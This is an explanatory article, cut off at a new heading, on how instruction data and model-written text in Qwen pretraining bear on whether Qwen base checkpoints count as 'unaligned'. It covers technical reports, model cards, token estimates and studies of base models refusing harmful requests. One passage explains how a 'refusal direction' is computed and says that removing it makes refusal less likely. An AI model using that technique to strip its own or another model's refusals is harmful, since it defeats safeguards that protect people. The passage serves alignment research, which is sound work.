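# Instruction-like and synthetic data in Qwen pretraining, and whether Qwen base models are unaligned

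## What a base model is, and three meanings of "unaligned"

Qwen is a family of large language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. For many of these models, Alibaba publishes two sets of weights (the numbers set during training). One is the base checkpoint, labeled "base" or "pre-trained only". The other is the instruct model, a chat assistant that Alibaba makes by training the base checkpoint further.

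Researchers often call the base checkpoint "unaligned", meaning roughly that nobody has yet trained it to be helpful or to refuse harmful requests. That description is open to doubt for Qwen, because Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) write in *Qwen Technical Report* that they included instruction data in pretraining, the stage before any assistant training. The word "unaligned" also covers at least three claims, and some can be true while others are false.

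### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a page of the developers' documentation, gives the word "tokenization" as an example: it splits into "token" and "ization". For any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Pretraining adjusts the weights, over an enormous body of text, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Written out, training lowers the loss

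L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. Nothing in the formula refers to requests, answers or people. For the first Qwen models, Bai and colleagues assembled up to 3 trillion tokens, including web documents, encyclopedias, books and code.

A model with only this training continues text. If the text is a question, the continuation may be an answer, or it may be four more questions, as on a quiz sheet. To get an assistant, developers go on to supervised fine-tuning (SFT): they train the model on conversations in which a good response follows each request. Bai and colleagues kept next-token prediction as the task here and changed what counted. They masked the system text and the user's turns, so that only the tokens of the response entered the loss:

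L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with mₜ = 1 inside a response and 0 elsewhere.

Their conversations covered several styles of dialogue, and the team also annotated data on safety concerns such as violence, bias and pornography.

Preference training comes next. Annotators score several responses to the same request, and a separate "reward model" learns from pairs of responses to give the better one a higher score. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant's weights so that its responses get higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference copy of itself. For the 2023 Qwen models, training maximised roughly the reward minus a penalty of 0.04 times a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities had moved from the reference copy's.

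Newer recipes vary the stages and their order. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a Qwen model that also takes images and video, lists SFT, then distillation (a smaller model learns from a stronger one), then reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks. These later stages are commonly called "post-training", but the developer decides where pretraining ends.

That boundary used to be fairly easy to see, but many developers now blur it by finishing pretraining with an annealing stage, also called mid-training. *ReMiT* (2026) describes how the data in this stage shifts from general web text to a smaller, better selection while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, drops quickly to nearly zero. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a common schedule that raises the learning rate over a short warm-up, holds it constant for most of the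 run and then lets it decay. Developers commonly save their best data for the fast part of the decay.

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, lists instruction following among the skills emphasised by the curated or synthetic text in that selection, along with reasoning, coding and science. This matters for Qwen because it means a developer can train a model on requests and responses at the very end of pretraining and still release the result as "base".

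*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages of pretraining. The first, a general stage, uses more than 30 trillion tokens. The second uses about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. The last uses long documents.

Such mixtures can contain both instruction data and synthetic data. Instruction data pairs a request with a response that carries it out, such as "Translate this sentence into French" followed by the French sentence. Synthetic data is text that a language model wrote or rewrote. A physics textbook paraphrased by a model is only synthetic data, while a homework question with a teacher's answer is only instruction data. Transcripts of an earlier assistant's conversations are both, and they are the most likely to pass on an assistant's habits, including refusals.

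### Why developers release base checkpoints

Qwen matters to this question partly because so many people use it. It is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The first release, in 2023, paired base models of 7 and 14 billion parameters (individual weights) with "Chat" versions. The Qwen team lists seven sizes for Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each with a base and an instruct variant.

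Qwen's model names are easy to misread because the naming convention changed. Qwen2 changed the label for post-trained models from "Chat" to "Instruct", with no change of meaning, and base checkpoints still had no suffix. In Qwen3, base checkpoints end in "-Base", and a name with no suffix belongs to a post-trained model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. So Qwen2.5-7B is a base checkpoint, but Qwen3-4B is an assistant.

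In November, Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reported that Alibaba had kept the weights of its newest flagship closed, unlike those of earlier flagships. A smaller Qwen4 model with open weights followed in December, but TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) mentions no base version of it.

A base checkpoint is a poor chatbot. In the model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base (2026), Qwen lists the intended uses as fine-tuning, in-context learning experiments and other research or development, "not direct interaction". Whoever fine-tunes the model supplies the later training. For example, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trains Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of about 20,000 mathematics or puzzle examples and tracks their scores during training. The first row of each table shows the base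 checkpoint before this training. *AlphaAlign* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to teach safety, includes the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B among its starting models.

In-context learning does not change a model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples before the real request, and the model continues the pattern. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used as few as three fixed examples to get assistant-style answers from base models.

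Researchers also use base checkpoints as a baseline. If the base checkpoint and the instruct model differ only by post-training, then any difference in their behaviour is an effect of post-training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares more than a hundred base and "aligned" models in pairs, many of them from Qwen, in sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Each comparison measures what post-training added to a particular checkpoint. Treating that difference as the effect of all alignment training also requires assuming that the base checkpoint had received none, which not everyone accepts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as its main base model and calls it relatively "clean", because nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on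 other models' outputs.

### The chat template

An instruct model receives conversations in a fixed layout called the chat template. The template uses control tokens, which are vocabulary entries that mark structure and don't stand for words. As plain text, the question "How many legs does a spider have?" is the entire input. In Qwen's template, the input starts with a control token that opens a turn, followed by the word "user", a line break, the question, and a control token that closes the turn. The input ends with another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model writes from there.

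If a model has seen many conversations in this layout, the text up to the word "assistant" is strong evidence that a helpful reply comes next. The bare sentence is much weaker evidence. The same weights can therefore look more or less like an assistant depending on the layout, so anyone reporting a test of a base checkpoint has to specify which layout they used.

In its general documentation, Qwen describes base models as ones that "do not know the predefined chat template". But in the card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the team writes that it trained the control tokens so that users can apply LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Otherwise, users might also have to train the table that holds one vector per vocabulary entry. This model's table has 248,320 rows of 4,096 numbers, about a billion in all, so not having to train it is a real convenience.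 The control tokens must have appeared somewhere in training, but the card does not describe the text that surrounded them.

### Three senses of "unaligned"

In the most literal sense, a checkpoint is "unaligned" if its developer has declared no post-training. This sense concerns the developer's procedure, and the evidence for it is the developer's own documentation, which can be inconsistent. For example, the model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base describes it as a "pre-trained only model" but later lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second description may be left over from the instruct model's card, though that is a guess.

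One user, who wanted a clean starting point for a training pipeline, asked Qwen on the model's discussion page which of the two was right. The user wanted a checkpoint with no SFT, preference training, safety training, tool-use training, or continued pretraining on instruction or chat data. A developer could truthfully rule out the first four and report no post-training, but the checkpoint would still fail this user's test if its continued pretraining had included instruction or chat data.

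In a second sense, "unaligned" means that the model does not act like an assistant, which is what the user feared the checkpoint already did. Such a model does not reliably treat a request as something to answer, and it does not decline harmful requests. The evidence comes from prompting the model and scoring its output. One score is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines under a stated scoring rule. Assistant-like behaviour comes in degrees and varies with the prompt, so a simple yes or no will often not describe it well.

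Authors switch between these two senses. Bai and colleagues compare on benchmarks what they call "base language models without alignment", meaning models before post-training. A page later they write that pretrained models are "not aligned with human behavior" and therefore mostly unsuitable as assistants, which is a claim about how the models behave. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, combines the two senses by defining models that have only been pretrained as ones that complete text and do not follow instructions.

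The third sense concerns the inside of the model. Suppose that an instruct model refuses a request for a bomb recipe. Some internal process produces the refusal, and one can ask whether the base checkpoint already contains that process. "Unaligned" then means that the base checkpoint and the instruct model share no such mechanism. The usual object of study is the refusal direction. While a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. Researchers average the activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

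r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

Adding r to the activations during a run should make the model more likely to refuse, and removing it should make refusal less likely. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) computes a direction of this kind for a base, an SFT and an instruct model. It compares these directions and tests whether the base model's direction steers the later models as well as their own do. The reverse transfer, from instruct to base, is also possible and may give a different result. A base checkpoint might have a usable direction and still seldom refuse, if ordinary prompts seldom activate it.

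A hypothetical example shows how the first two senses differ. A company pretrains a model on 5 trillion tokens, including 10 billion tokens of transcripts in which its previous assistant answers politely and declines to write phishing emails. The company publishes the weights from the last day of pretraining as "base". It has done no SFT or preference training, so the checkpoint is unaligned in the sense that it has had no declared post-training. But when a user asks for a phishing email, the model refuses, so its behaviour is not unaligned. Finding out whether this refusal uses the same internal mechanism as the later instruct model's would require examining the model's internals.

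Conversely, a model that has had post-training may neither chat nor refuse requests. For example, a company might fine-tune a base checkpoint only to turn English sentences into database queries.

### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

A base model has only been trained to predict the next token, but whether it has learned to act as an assistant depends on its training data. If the data contain many transcripts in which an assistant answers and refuses, a good predictor of those transcripts has to produce answers and refusals whenever the context looks like one of them. *From Tokens To Agents* comes close to arguing that the objective alone rules this out when it explains that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately because text prediction was their only objective.

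SFT is the clearest evidence, which Bai and colleagues describe as next-token prediction on such transcripts with a mask. Without the mask, the model also learns to predict the user's side of the conversation, but it still learns the assistant's.

The amount of instruction data in pretraining also matters, because even a small share can exceed all the data used in SFT. The SFT run for the 2023 Qwen models took 4,000 steps with batches of 128 sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. That is at most about a billion tokens, against up to 3 trillion in pretraining. If 0.1% of a 3-trillion-token corpus were instruction data, the model would be trained on about three times as much of it before SFT as during SFT.

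The comparison is crude. SFT comes last, without other text mixed in, while instruction data in pretraining is mixed with a great deal of other text that moves the weights in other directions. But the peak learning rate in pretraining was 150 times higher than in SFT, so each update could be much larger. How these effects balance is an empirical question, and the answer depends first on what the developers put into the corpus.

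## What Qwen's reports disclose about pretraining data, and what they omit

Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but not the text it trained them on. Outsiders have to rely on technical reports, which usually spend about a page on pretraining data, and on the model cards that accompany the weights. With each generation up to Qwen3, the reports describe a larger role for text written by earlier Qwen models. They usually give the total number of tokens but almost never the share of any one type of data.

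### From Qwen to Qwen2

Bai and colleagues justify the instruction data in the 2023 models by citing earlier studies, in which pretraining on "multi-task instructions" raised scores on tasks given with no worked examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). "Multi-task instructions" usually means standard language tasks turned into requests, such as a film review followed by a request to label it positive or negative, and then the label. A model could learn a lot about carrying out requests from such text without seeing a chatty reply or a refusal. Bai and colleagues don't describe their data in enough detail to show whether it looked like this.

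Instruction data can easily contain test questions. To protect its benchmark scores, the team deleted every instruction sample that shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens) with any test set used in its own evaluation. It did not check other benchmarks because there were too many. The filter misses paraphrased test questions. It would also normally have kept a transcript of an assistant declining a request.

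Besides rules and text-quality models, Bai and colleagues used models that flag offensive or inappropriate material to filter web text. They don't publish a threshold or the amount of text they dropped. So even the first Qwen base checkpoints learned from web text with some of this material removed, which might make their output milder regardless of any instruction data.

The 2023 report describes nothing like an annealing stage. The learning rate followed a smooth curve down to a tenth of its peak, and the report describes no change in the data mixture during training. The amount of text varied with model size, from 2.2 trillion tokens for the 1.8-billion-parameter model to 3 trillion for the 14-billion-parameter model.

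The Qwen team doesn't seem to have published a technical report on the next generation, Qwen1.5. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) put Qwen1.5's pretraining data at 3 trillion tokens. They also write that Qwen2's pretraining includes instruction data, "similar to previous Qwen models". This suggests that Qwen1.5's did too, though they don't name Qwen1.5 there.

The Qwen2 Technical Report describes a corpus of 7 trillion tokens. The Qwen team used Qwen models to filter out poor text and to write new pretraining text, but the report doesn't specify which models or how much text they wrote. The team also tried a looser quality threshold, which gave 12 trillion tokens but no significantly better model, so they kept the smaller corpus for most sizes and used the larger one only for Qwen2-0.5B. Comparisons between Qwen2-0.5B and the larger base models therefore involve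 different data as well as different sizes.

In their introduction, Yang and colleagues describe the Qwen2 base models as "pre-trained but unaligned to human preferences" and say that post-training enables the models to follow instructions effectively. A few pages later, they write that they included multi-task instruction data in pretraining "to enhance in-context learning and instruction-following abilities". Both statements can be true if the models start learning to follow instructions in pretraining and finish in post-training. But someone who read only the introduction would probably assume that the base models had not been trained on instruction data.

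### Qwen2.5 and its specialised models

According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the pretraining corpus grew from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, and the team used earlier assistants at several points in preparing it. Qwen2-Instruct models scored training samples for quality on several dimensions, and the team filtered the data by those scores. These models also sorted documents by subject, so that the team could include less e-commerce, social media and entertainment and more science, technology and academic research. In these roles the assistants only helped select existing documents. Their selection could favour text that reads like an assistant's own explanations, although the team reports no measurement of this.

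Two assistant models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, also generated some of the pretraining text, mainly in mathematics, code and general knowledge. The team then filtered this synthetic data with reward models, which are used in preference training to score responses. It used a general reward model, which it calls proprietary, and Qwen2-Math-RM-72B, which specialises in mathematics.

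This closely resembles rejection sampling, a common way of preparing fine-tuning data in which developers generate many responses to a request, score them and keep the best. Here, too, an instruct model generated text, a reward model scored it and the team kept the better part, but the team used the result for pretraining. A good score from the mathematical reward model mostly reflects a correct answer, while a good score from the general one could reflect much more than correctness. In Qwen2.5's post-training, the team used a reward model to judge helpfulness, harmlessness and other qualities, but it doesn't specify whether the same model had filtered the pretraining text.

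The team lists instruction data among the pretraining ingredients for Qwen and Qwen2, but not for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's pretraining data still included some instruction-like text, because the team added the training data of two specialised models, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, and the mathematical data includes questions followed by answers.

In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain how they built the mathematical data. They trained a small classifier to tell mathematical text from general text, ran it over a web crawl, and retrained it as the collection grew. They used the web addresses of the pages it found to find more pages. After removing near-duplicates, they used Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct to rate the candidates and prioritized those with high scores.

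Next they gave the collected documents to Qwen2-72B-Instruct as reference material. The model extracted and refined existing question-answer pairs from the documents and generated new ones. The finished collection, Qwen Math Corpus v1, has about 700 billion tokens.

The team continued pretraining Qwen2 checkpoints on this corpus to produce the Qwen2-Math base models. It then post-trained them with SFT on responses chosen by a reward model, followed by reinforcement learning. The team used the largest resulting assistant, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to generate additional queries and responses for Qwen Math Corpus v2, which has over 1 trillion tokens. It also added more web pages, books and code, especially in Chinese.

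Qwen2.5-Math's base checkpoints were therefore trained on the output of a model that had gone through SFT and reinforcement learning. They are still unaligned in the sense that the team reports no post-training of the checkpoints. They also started from Qwen2.5 base models, whose corpus already included Qwen2.5-Math data, so they may have trained on some of the same pairs twice.

Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe their synthetic data much more briefly in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*. They generated it with CodeQwen1.5, an earlier coding model, and kept only the code that executed. They call the data "large-scale" but don't give its size or format, or specify whether they used the base or chat version of CodeQwen1.5. The execution check would probably have removed refusals, since they contain no code to run, but it might have kept a friendly introduction above a working function.

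Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on 5.2 trillion tokens of single files and other text, then on about 300 billion tokens from whole code repositories. For the 5.2 trillion, the team chose 70% code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics. In a trial on the 7-billion-parameter model, this mixture averaged 55.0 across coding, mathematics and general benchmarks, compared with 31.3 for code alone. The mathematics, roughly 520 billion tokens, comes from the Qwen2.5-Math corpus. That corpus contains question-answer pairs, so the base model for code was trained on them, even though Hui and colleagues discuss instruction data only under post-training.

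Qwen2.5 also has 22 control tokens, up from 3 in its predecessors, and all its models share them. Its base checkpoints therefore have vocabulary entries for the tokens that mark turns in a conversation, but the team doesn't specify whether those tokens appeared in training. The team writes in the introduction that pretraining is "staged to allow transitions among different mixtures". That sounds like a late change of data, but the only late stage the team describes is an extension to longer texts.

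### Qwen3's trillions

The corpus doubled again for Qwen3, to 36 trillion tokens. *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder models synthesised "trillions of text tokens" for it, in formats including textbooks, question-answering, instructions and code snippets, across dozens of domains. This description is much broader than the one for Qwen2.5, and it explicitly mentions instructions.

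The team also used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, to transcribe a large number of PDF-like documents, and then used Qwen2.5 to refine the transcriptions. The team puts the yield of this process at "trillions in total" as well. The text counts as synthetic to the extent that Qwen2.5 paraphrased the original wording instead of only making repairs such as fixing broken lines.

Without a suffix, "Qwen2.5" can mean the base checkpoint or the whole family, so it isn't certain which versions generated the synthetic text. Instruct models probably generated most of it, because the team had used them for this purpose one generation earlier and they are the obvious choice for writing instructions on demand.

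The team also labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety, and used the labels to adjust the data mixture sample by sample. It doesn't explain what it did with text that scored badly on safety. Deleting that text would give the model fewer harmful examples to imitate but would not teach it to refuse anything. Keeping the text at a lower weight would have a weaker effect.

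The Qwen3 Technical Report calls the second stage of pretraining, which used 5 trillion tokens, the reasoning stage. This stage can fairly be called annealing-like, because late in training the team shifted the data toward selected and synthetic text and made the learning rate, and so the size of the updates, fall faster. The report does not use the word "annealing", however, and the end of the stage fits the term less well, since training continued afterwards on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and the report gives neither the final learning rate nor the decay curve.

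### Mid-training and model cards in 2026

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a late stage. It describes a coding model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The Qwen team put the Qwen3-Next base model through "mid-training" on trillions of tokens before starting SFT.

The team wanted to use only as much synthetic data in mid-training as the model needed to be reliable on common user tasks. It worried that too much would make responses less varied and the model harder to adapt later. The synthetic text came largely from one assistant model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, which wrote questions and answers based on web documents. It also worked on software tasks as an agent, calling tools over many turns in six agent frameworks. The team kept the transcripts after removing failed tasks, malformed tool calls and runs without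 a proper ending.

The Qwen team also added "a small amount of instruction-following data". Natural documents dominate the mixture, so the team expected that instruction following "may not emerge reliably" during the stage. It wanted the model to have the skill early so that the team could monitor its performance on downstream tasks. The team therefore deliberately trained the model to follow instructions before SFT, for a reason unrelated to safety. It mentions data on safety behaviours only under SFT.

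Some of the mid-training examples that taught the model to fill gaps in code were also embedded in ChatML, the conversation format that Qwen's chat template uses. These examples would not by themselves teach a model to chat, because the task is code completion. But they show that Qwen's training text can include the markers for conversation turns before post-training.

The team describes the mid-training data as mostly natural, but this depends on a generous definition that includes web documents the same 480-billion-parameter assistant rewrote as clean, structured pages, without advertisements and leftover formatting. These pages are synthetic if the term covers anything a model rewrote. In the team's own tests, rewriting raised the score on MultiPL-E, a code-generation benchmark, from 36.02 to 48.35.

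Qwen released both a base and an instruct version of Qwen3-Coder-Next. The released base is almost certainly the model after mid-training, which means that it has trained on agent transcripts, instruction-following data and some text in chat format. Its model card gives the training stage as "Pretraining" and doesn't name the exact checkpoint, but it also lists tool calling, recovery from errors, a context of 262,144 tokens and support for more than 370 programming languages. The context length and the number of languages match the report's account of mid-training, and the agent transcripts would explain the tool calling.

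Much less information is available about Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026. The base models' model cards refer readers to a blog post and don't give a token count or describe the pretraining text. According to The Decoder's article on the launch, the team credits the improvement over Qwen3 to a greatly expanded reinforcement learning phase.

Qwen's contradictory label for the 9-billion-parameter base model, "Pre-training & Post-training", also appears in the cards for Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base and Qwen3.5-2B-Base. The card for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base lists only "Pre-training". Yet all three cards repeat the "pre-trained only" description and the note on control tokens from the 9-billion-parameter model's card.

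A copying error is still the most likely explanation, but the smaller models may have gone through a step that the 35-billion-parameter model did not. The team post-trained Qwen3's smaller assistants by distillation from larger ones, and it might have applied this label to a similar step before the base release. Nothing published about Qwen3.5 supports that guess.

The user who asked about the label said that a general statement without details of the data would be enough, and that further training on raw text such as papers or code would still count as pretraining. Qwen had not replied on the discussion page by 28 July 2026.

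Later releases have added little. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reported open weights for that model without mentioning a base version. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of another Qwen3.6 model, reproduces Qwen's card, which describes the weights as "the post-trained model". In July, The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* reported that open weights for Qwen 3.8 were coming "soon" but did not mention a base checkpoint. Neither did TechNode's December report on the open-weight Qwen4 model. News articles often leave out base checkpoints, so this is weak evidence that none exist. As of December 2026, the Qwen3.5 models appear to be the newest Qwen base checkpoints with public cards.

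The table sets out what the team has declared for each model. "T" stands for trillion tokens and "B" for billion.

| Model | Training tokens | Instruction data | Synthetic data and its writer | Filters | Late stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | up to 3T | yes, amount not given | none declared | 13-gram overlap with tests; quality and offensive-content models | none declared |
| Qwen1.5 | 3T | implied by the Qwen2 report | no information | no information | no information |
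| Qwen2 | 7T (12T for the 0.5B model) | yes, "multi-task" | Qwen models, versions not given | rules and Qwen models | longer texts |
| Qwen2.5 | 18T | not listed, but includes Qwen2.5-Math data | Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-Instruct scores; reward models for synthetic text | longer texts; "staged" mixtures |
| Qwen2.5-Math | over 1T, on top of Qwen2.5 | question-answer pairs | Qwen2-72B-Instruct, then Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct | classifier; Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct scores | none declared |
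| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.5T, on top of Qwen2.5 | through the Qwen2.5-Math data | CodeQwen1.5 | synthetic code must run | whole repositories, about 300B |
| Qwen3 | 36T | "instructions" as a synthetic format | trillions from Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder | labels on over 30T, including safety | reasoning stage, about 5T; long documents |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | trillions, on top of Qwen3-Next | "a small amount" | Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct | removal of failed or malformed transcripts | mid-training |
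| Qwen3.5 | not in the base cards | not in the base cards | not in the base cards | not in the base cards | contradictory labels |

### How much text this could be

Qwen3 is the best case for an estimate because the team gives a total, the size of one late stage and a rough quantity of synthetic text. The reasoning stage is the easy part:

5 trillion ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 14% of pretraining.

The synthetic share requires an assumption about the word "trillions". If it means at least 2 trillion tokens, and all of them went into the corpus once, then the minimum is

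2 trillion ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 5.6%.

The refined PDF text could double this share. If it also comes to at least 2 trillion tokens, and the refinement counts as rewriting, then a language model wrote or rewrote at least 11% of the corpus. The true figures could be much higher, since "trillions" only implies a minimum of 2 trillion.

The timing of the synthetic data is also uncertain. Suppose there were exactly 2 trillion synthesised tokens. They would make up 5.6% of the reasoning stage if the team had spread them evenly over the whole run, and 40% if it had saved them all for that stage. The team writes that it increased the proportion of synthetic data in the reasoning stage, so the share should be above 5.6%.

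It helps to compare these quantities with an SFT run. For Qwen2.5, the team fine-tuned on over 1 million examples for two epochs, or passes through the data. In *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* it does not give the average length of an example, but it does note that responses in post-training are often under 2,000 tokens. Assuming 1,000 tokens per example gives

1 million examples × 1,000 tokens × 2 epochs = 2 billion tokens,

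which is a thousandth of 2 trillion.

This comparison uses a fine-tuning figure from Qwen2.5 and a synthetic-text figure from Qwen3, whose own fine-tuning set may have been larger. The assumed example length could also be wrong, but probably not by enough to reverse the result. The maximum sequence length in Qwen2.5's SFT was 32,768 tokens. If all one million examples had been that long, two epochs of training would have covered about 66 billion tokens, or 3.3% of 2 trillion. Elsewhere, the Qwen2.5 Technical Report refers to "millions" of examples, which would raise both estimates a few times over.

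A more serious problem is that much of Qwen3's synthetic text, such as textbook chapters, is not instruction data because it does not show a model how to respond to a request. But at the assumed length of 1,000 tokens per example, the question-answering and instruction data would need to make up only 0.1% of the 2 trillion tokens to match the Qwen2.5 fine-tuning run, and at 1% it would be ten times as large. The Qwen team lists both among its main formats, so it seems very likely that Qwen3's base checkpoints trained on more instruction data than a typical SFT run contains.

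Qwen2.5-Math allows a similar comparison within one model family. Yang and colleagues describe a main SFT set of 2.5 million step-by-step solutions, each at most 4,096 tokens long, and trained on it for three epochs. That is at most 31 billion tokens, excluding a separate set of solutions that use a Python interpreter. The pretraining corpus, Qwen Math Corpus v2, has over 1 trillion tokens. If question-answer pairs made up more than about 3% of it, the base model trained on more question-answer tokens than the instruct model did in this part of SFT. The team doesn't publish the percentage.

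These figures are only token counts, so tests are needed to determine whether Qwen base models answer or refuse like assistants and, if they do, whether this text is the reason.

### What the reports leave out

The most basic omission is that no Qwen report gives the percentage of the whole corpus that was instruction data or the percentage that was synthetic. At this scale, even a small percentage can be a lot of data. Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training included a "small amount" of instruction-following data. If that was 0.1% of 2 trillion tokens, it would be as large as the estimated fine-tuning run for Qwen2.5.

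The format of the instruction data is also mostly unknown. A question and its answer might appear as plain paragraphs, as a textbook exercise, or as turns in the chat template. The reports give only one explicit case, the code completion in ChatML for Qwen3-Coder-Next. For the general Qwen, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, the team doesn't say whether any pretraining text used the chat template, and the Qwen3.5 base cards mention only the control tokens.

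The team also does not disclose whether the synthetic text included refusals. Large numbers of refusals seem unlikely in some of the declared subjects. Algebra problems would rarely prompt a refusal, and checks for correct answers or working code would tend to remove any that occurred. Qwen3's "dozens of domains" are harder to judge, because a medical or legal question can easily lead an instruct model to decline or add a warning. The team may have searched for such responses and deleted them, or kept them without noticing.

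Qwen's pretraining data also contains synthetic text that the team did not make. The Qwen2.5 report acknowledges that overrepresented parts of the web often contain machine-generated content, and the team reduced the share of those parts. Some of that content may well come from other companies' chatbots and include their refusals. The team does not estimate how much remained, and a precise count of its own synthetic data would not include it.

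Finally, the reports list no public checkpoints from between pretraining stages. Alibaba has such checkpoints internally, since the team started Qwen2-Math from intermediate checkpoints of Qwen2. If researchers had the weights from just before and just after Qwen3's reasoning stage, they could run the same prompts on both and see what that stage's 5 trillion tokens changed.

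## Three views on whether Qwen base models are unaligned

Researchers disagree about how Qwen's instruction and synthetic data affected the base checkpoints. Some think the checkpoints are already partly instruction-tuned. Others think they are ordinary base models that learned to predict modern text, including AI assistants' responses. Many use them as models with no alignment training, because Qwen reports none and any refusals seem too weak to matter.

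### Already partly instruction-tuned

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) arrived at this view in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, while studying reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had made a reasoning model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model with no SFT first, and other groups tried to repeat this with Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues examined whether Qwen2.5's base models were a fair substitute for DeepSeek's. They found that the Qwen models answered mathematics questions most reliably when the prompt was the question alone, without a template.

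That is odd for a model that only continues text. Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the pretraining data, because Qwen2.5-Math's includes question-answer pairs from chat models. Suppose the Qwen team joined each question q to its answer o and trained on the result as ordinary text. Training then maximised

log p(q, o) = log p(q) + log p(o | q).

The second term is what SFT maximises, so pretraining on such pairs would amount to SFT without the mask. With no template between question and answer, the model would also learn to answer without one. Liu and colleagues write that if this hypothesis is right, the base models are "already SFT-like without templates", and researchers should be more careful about using them to reproduce R1-Zero. They call DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, "nearly pure" because it was the least likely to answer a question without a template.

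The hypothesis is mainly about Qwen2.5-Math, but Liu and colleagues extend it to the Qwen2.5 base models in general. This is reasonable because the general models' corpus included the Qwen2.5-Math data. However, the extended hypothesis covers only answers to mathematics questions, not refusals.

Some users had similar suspicions. In *Are Qwen models pretrained or continuously pretrained?*, a discussion on a public leaderboard for open models, djstrong pointed to the base models' high scores and to the chat template in their files. Another participant added that the models scored about 40 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and that a base model should score about 15 or less. The template is weak evidence, because a developer can ship the same settings file with both the base and chat versions of a model.

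A sample of output that djstrong posted is more informative. It starts with "What is love?" and adds another question about being in love. It then turns the two questions into a multiple-choice exercise on whether they are paraphrases, picks an answer, ends the document and starts a new exercise between a "Human" and an "Assistant". djstrong concluded that instruction data had a very high weight in training. The sample does look like instruction data, but the model never explains what love is. It writes the requests as well as the responses, as one might expect from a model trained on such data without SFT's mask. The sample is therefore better evidence about what was in the corpus than about whether the model acts as an assistant.

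The leaderboard's staff wrote that they had asked Qwen's developers, but the discussion doesn't contain a reply.

### Still a base model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested three base models, including Qwen1.5-0.5B, and found that they refused many harmful requests. They argue that models develop the ability to refuse during pretraining, and that chat fine-tuning often just strengthens it.

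On this view, a base model refuses because it is predicting text, and assistants in modern text often decline harmful requests. One commenter on the post noted that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". The same model can write either character's lines, so a refusal may reflect the character in the prompt more than any general tendency of the model.

The best evidence for this comes from Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, which Kissane and colleagues included because its training data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It refused too. A commenter still suspected that developers had given these "base" models some safety fine-tuning before release, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is known.

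One of the post's authors then tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused every request when the prompt opened with a description of an AI assistant giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The description came from Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA.

This was a quick check, and the author warned that Pythia often produced nonsense. Many of the refusals were also "incompetent", meaning the model claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Still, a short description of an assistant raised the refusal rate from 13% to 100% with no change to the weights. The sceptical commenter replied that this "changes my mind somewhat", but reported finding no refusals of this kind in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. If that search was thorough, Pythia was not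 repeating a stock phrase from its data, and where the refusals came from is still unexplained under the prediction account.

### Whether private data counts as the internet

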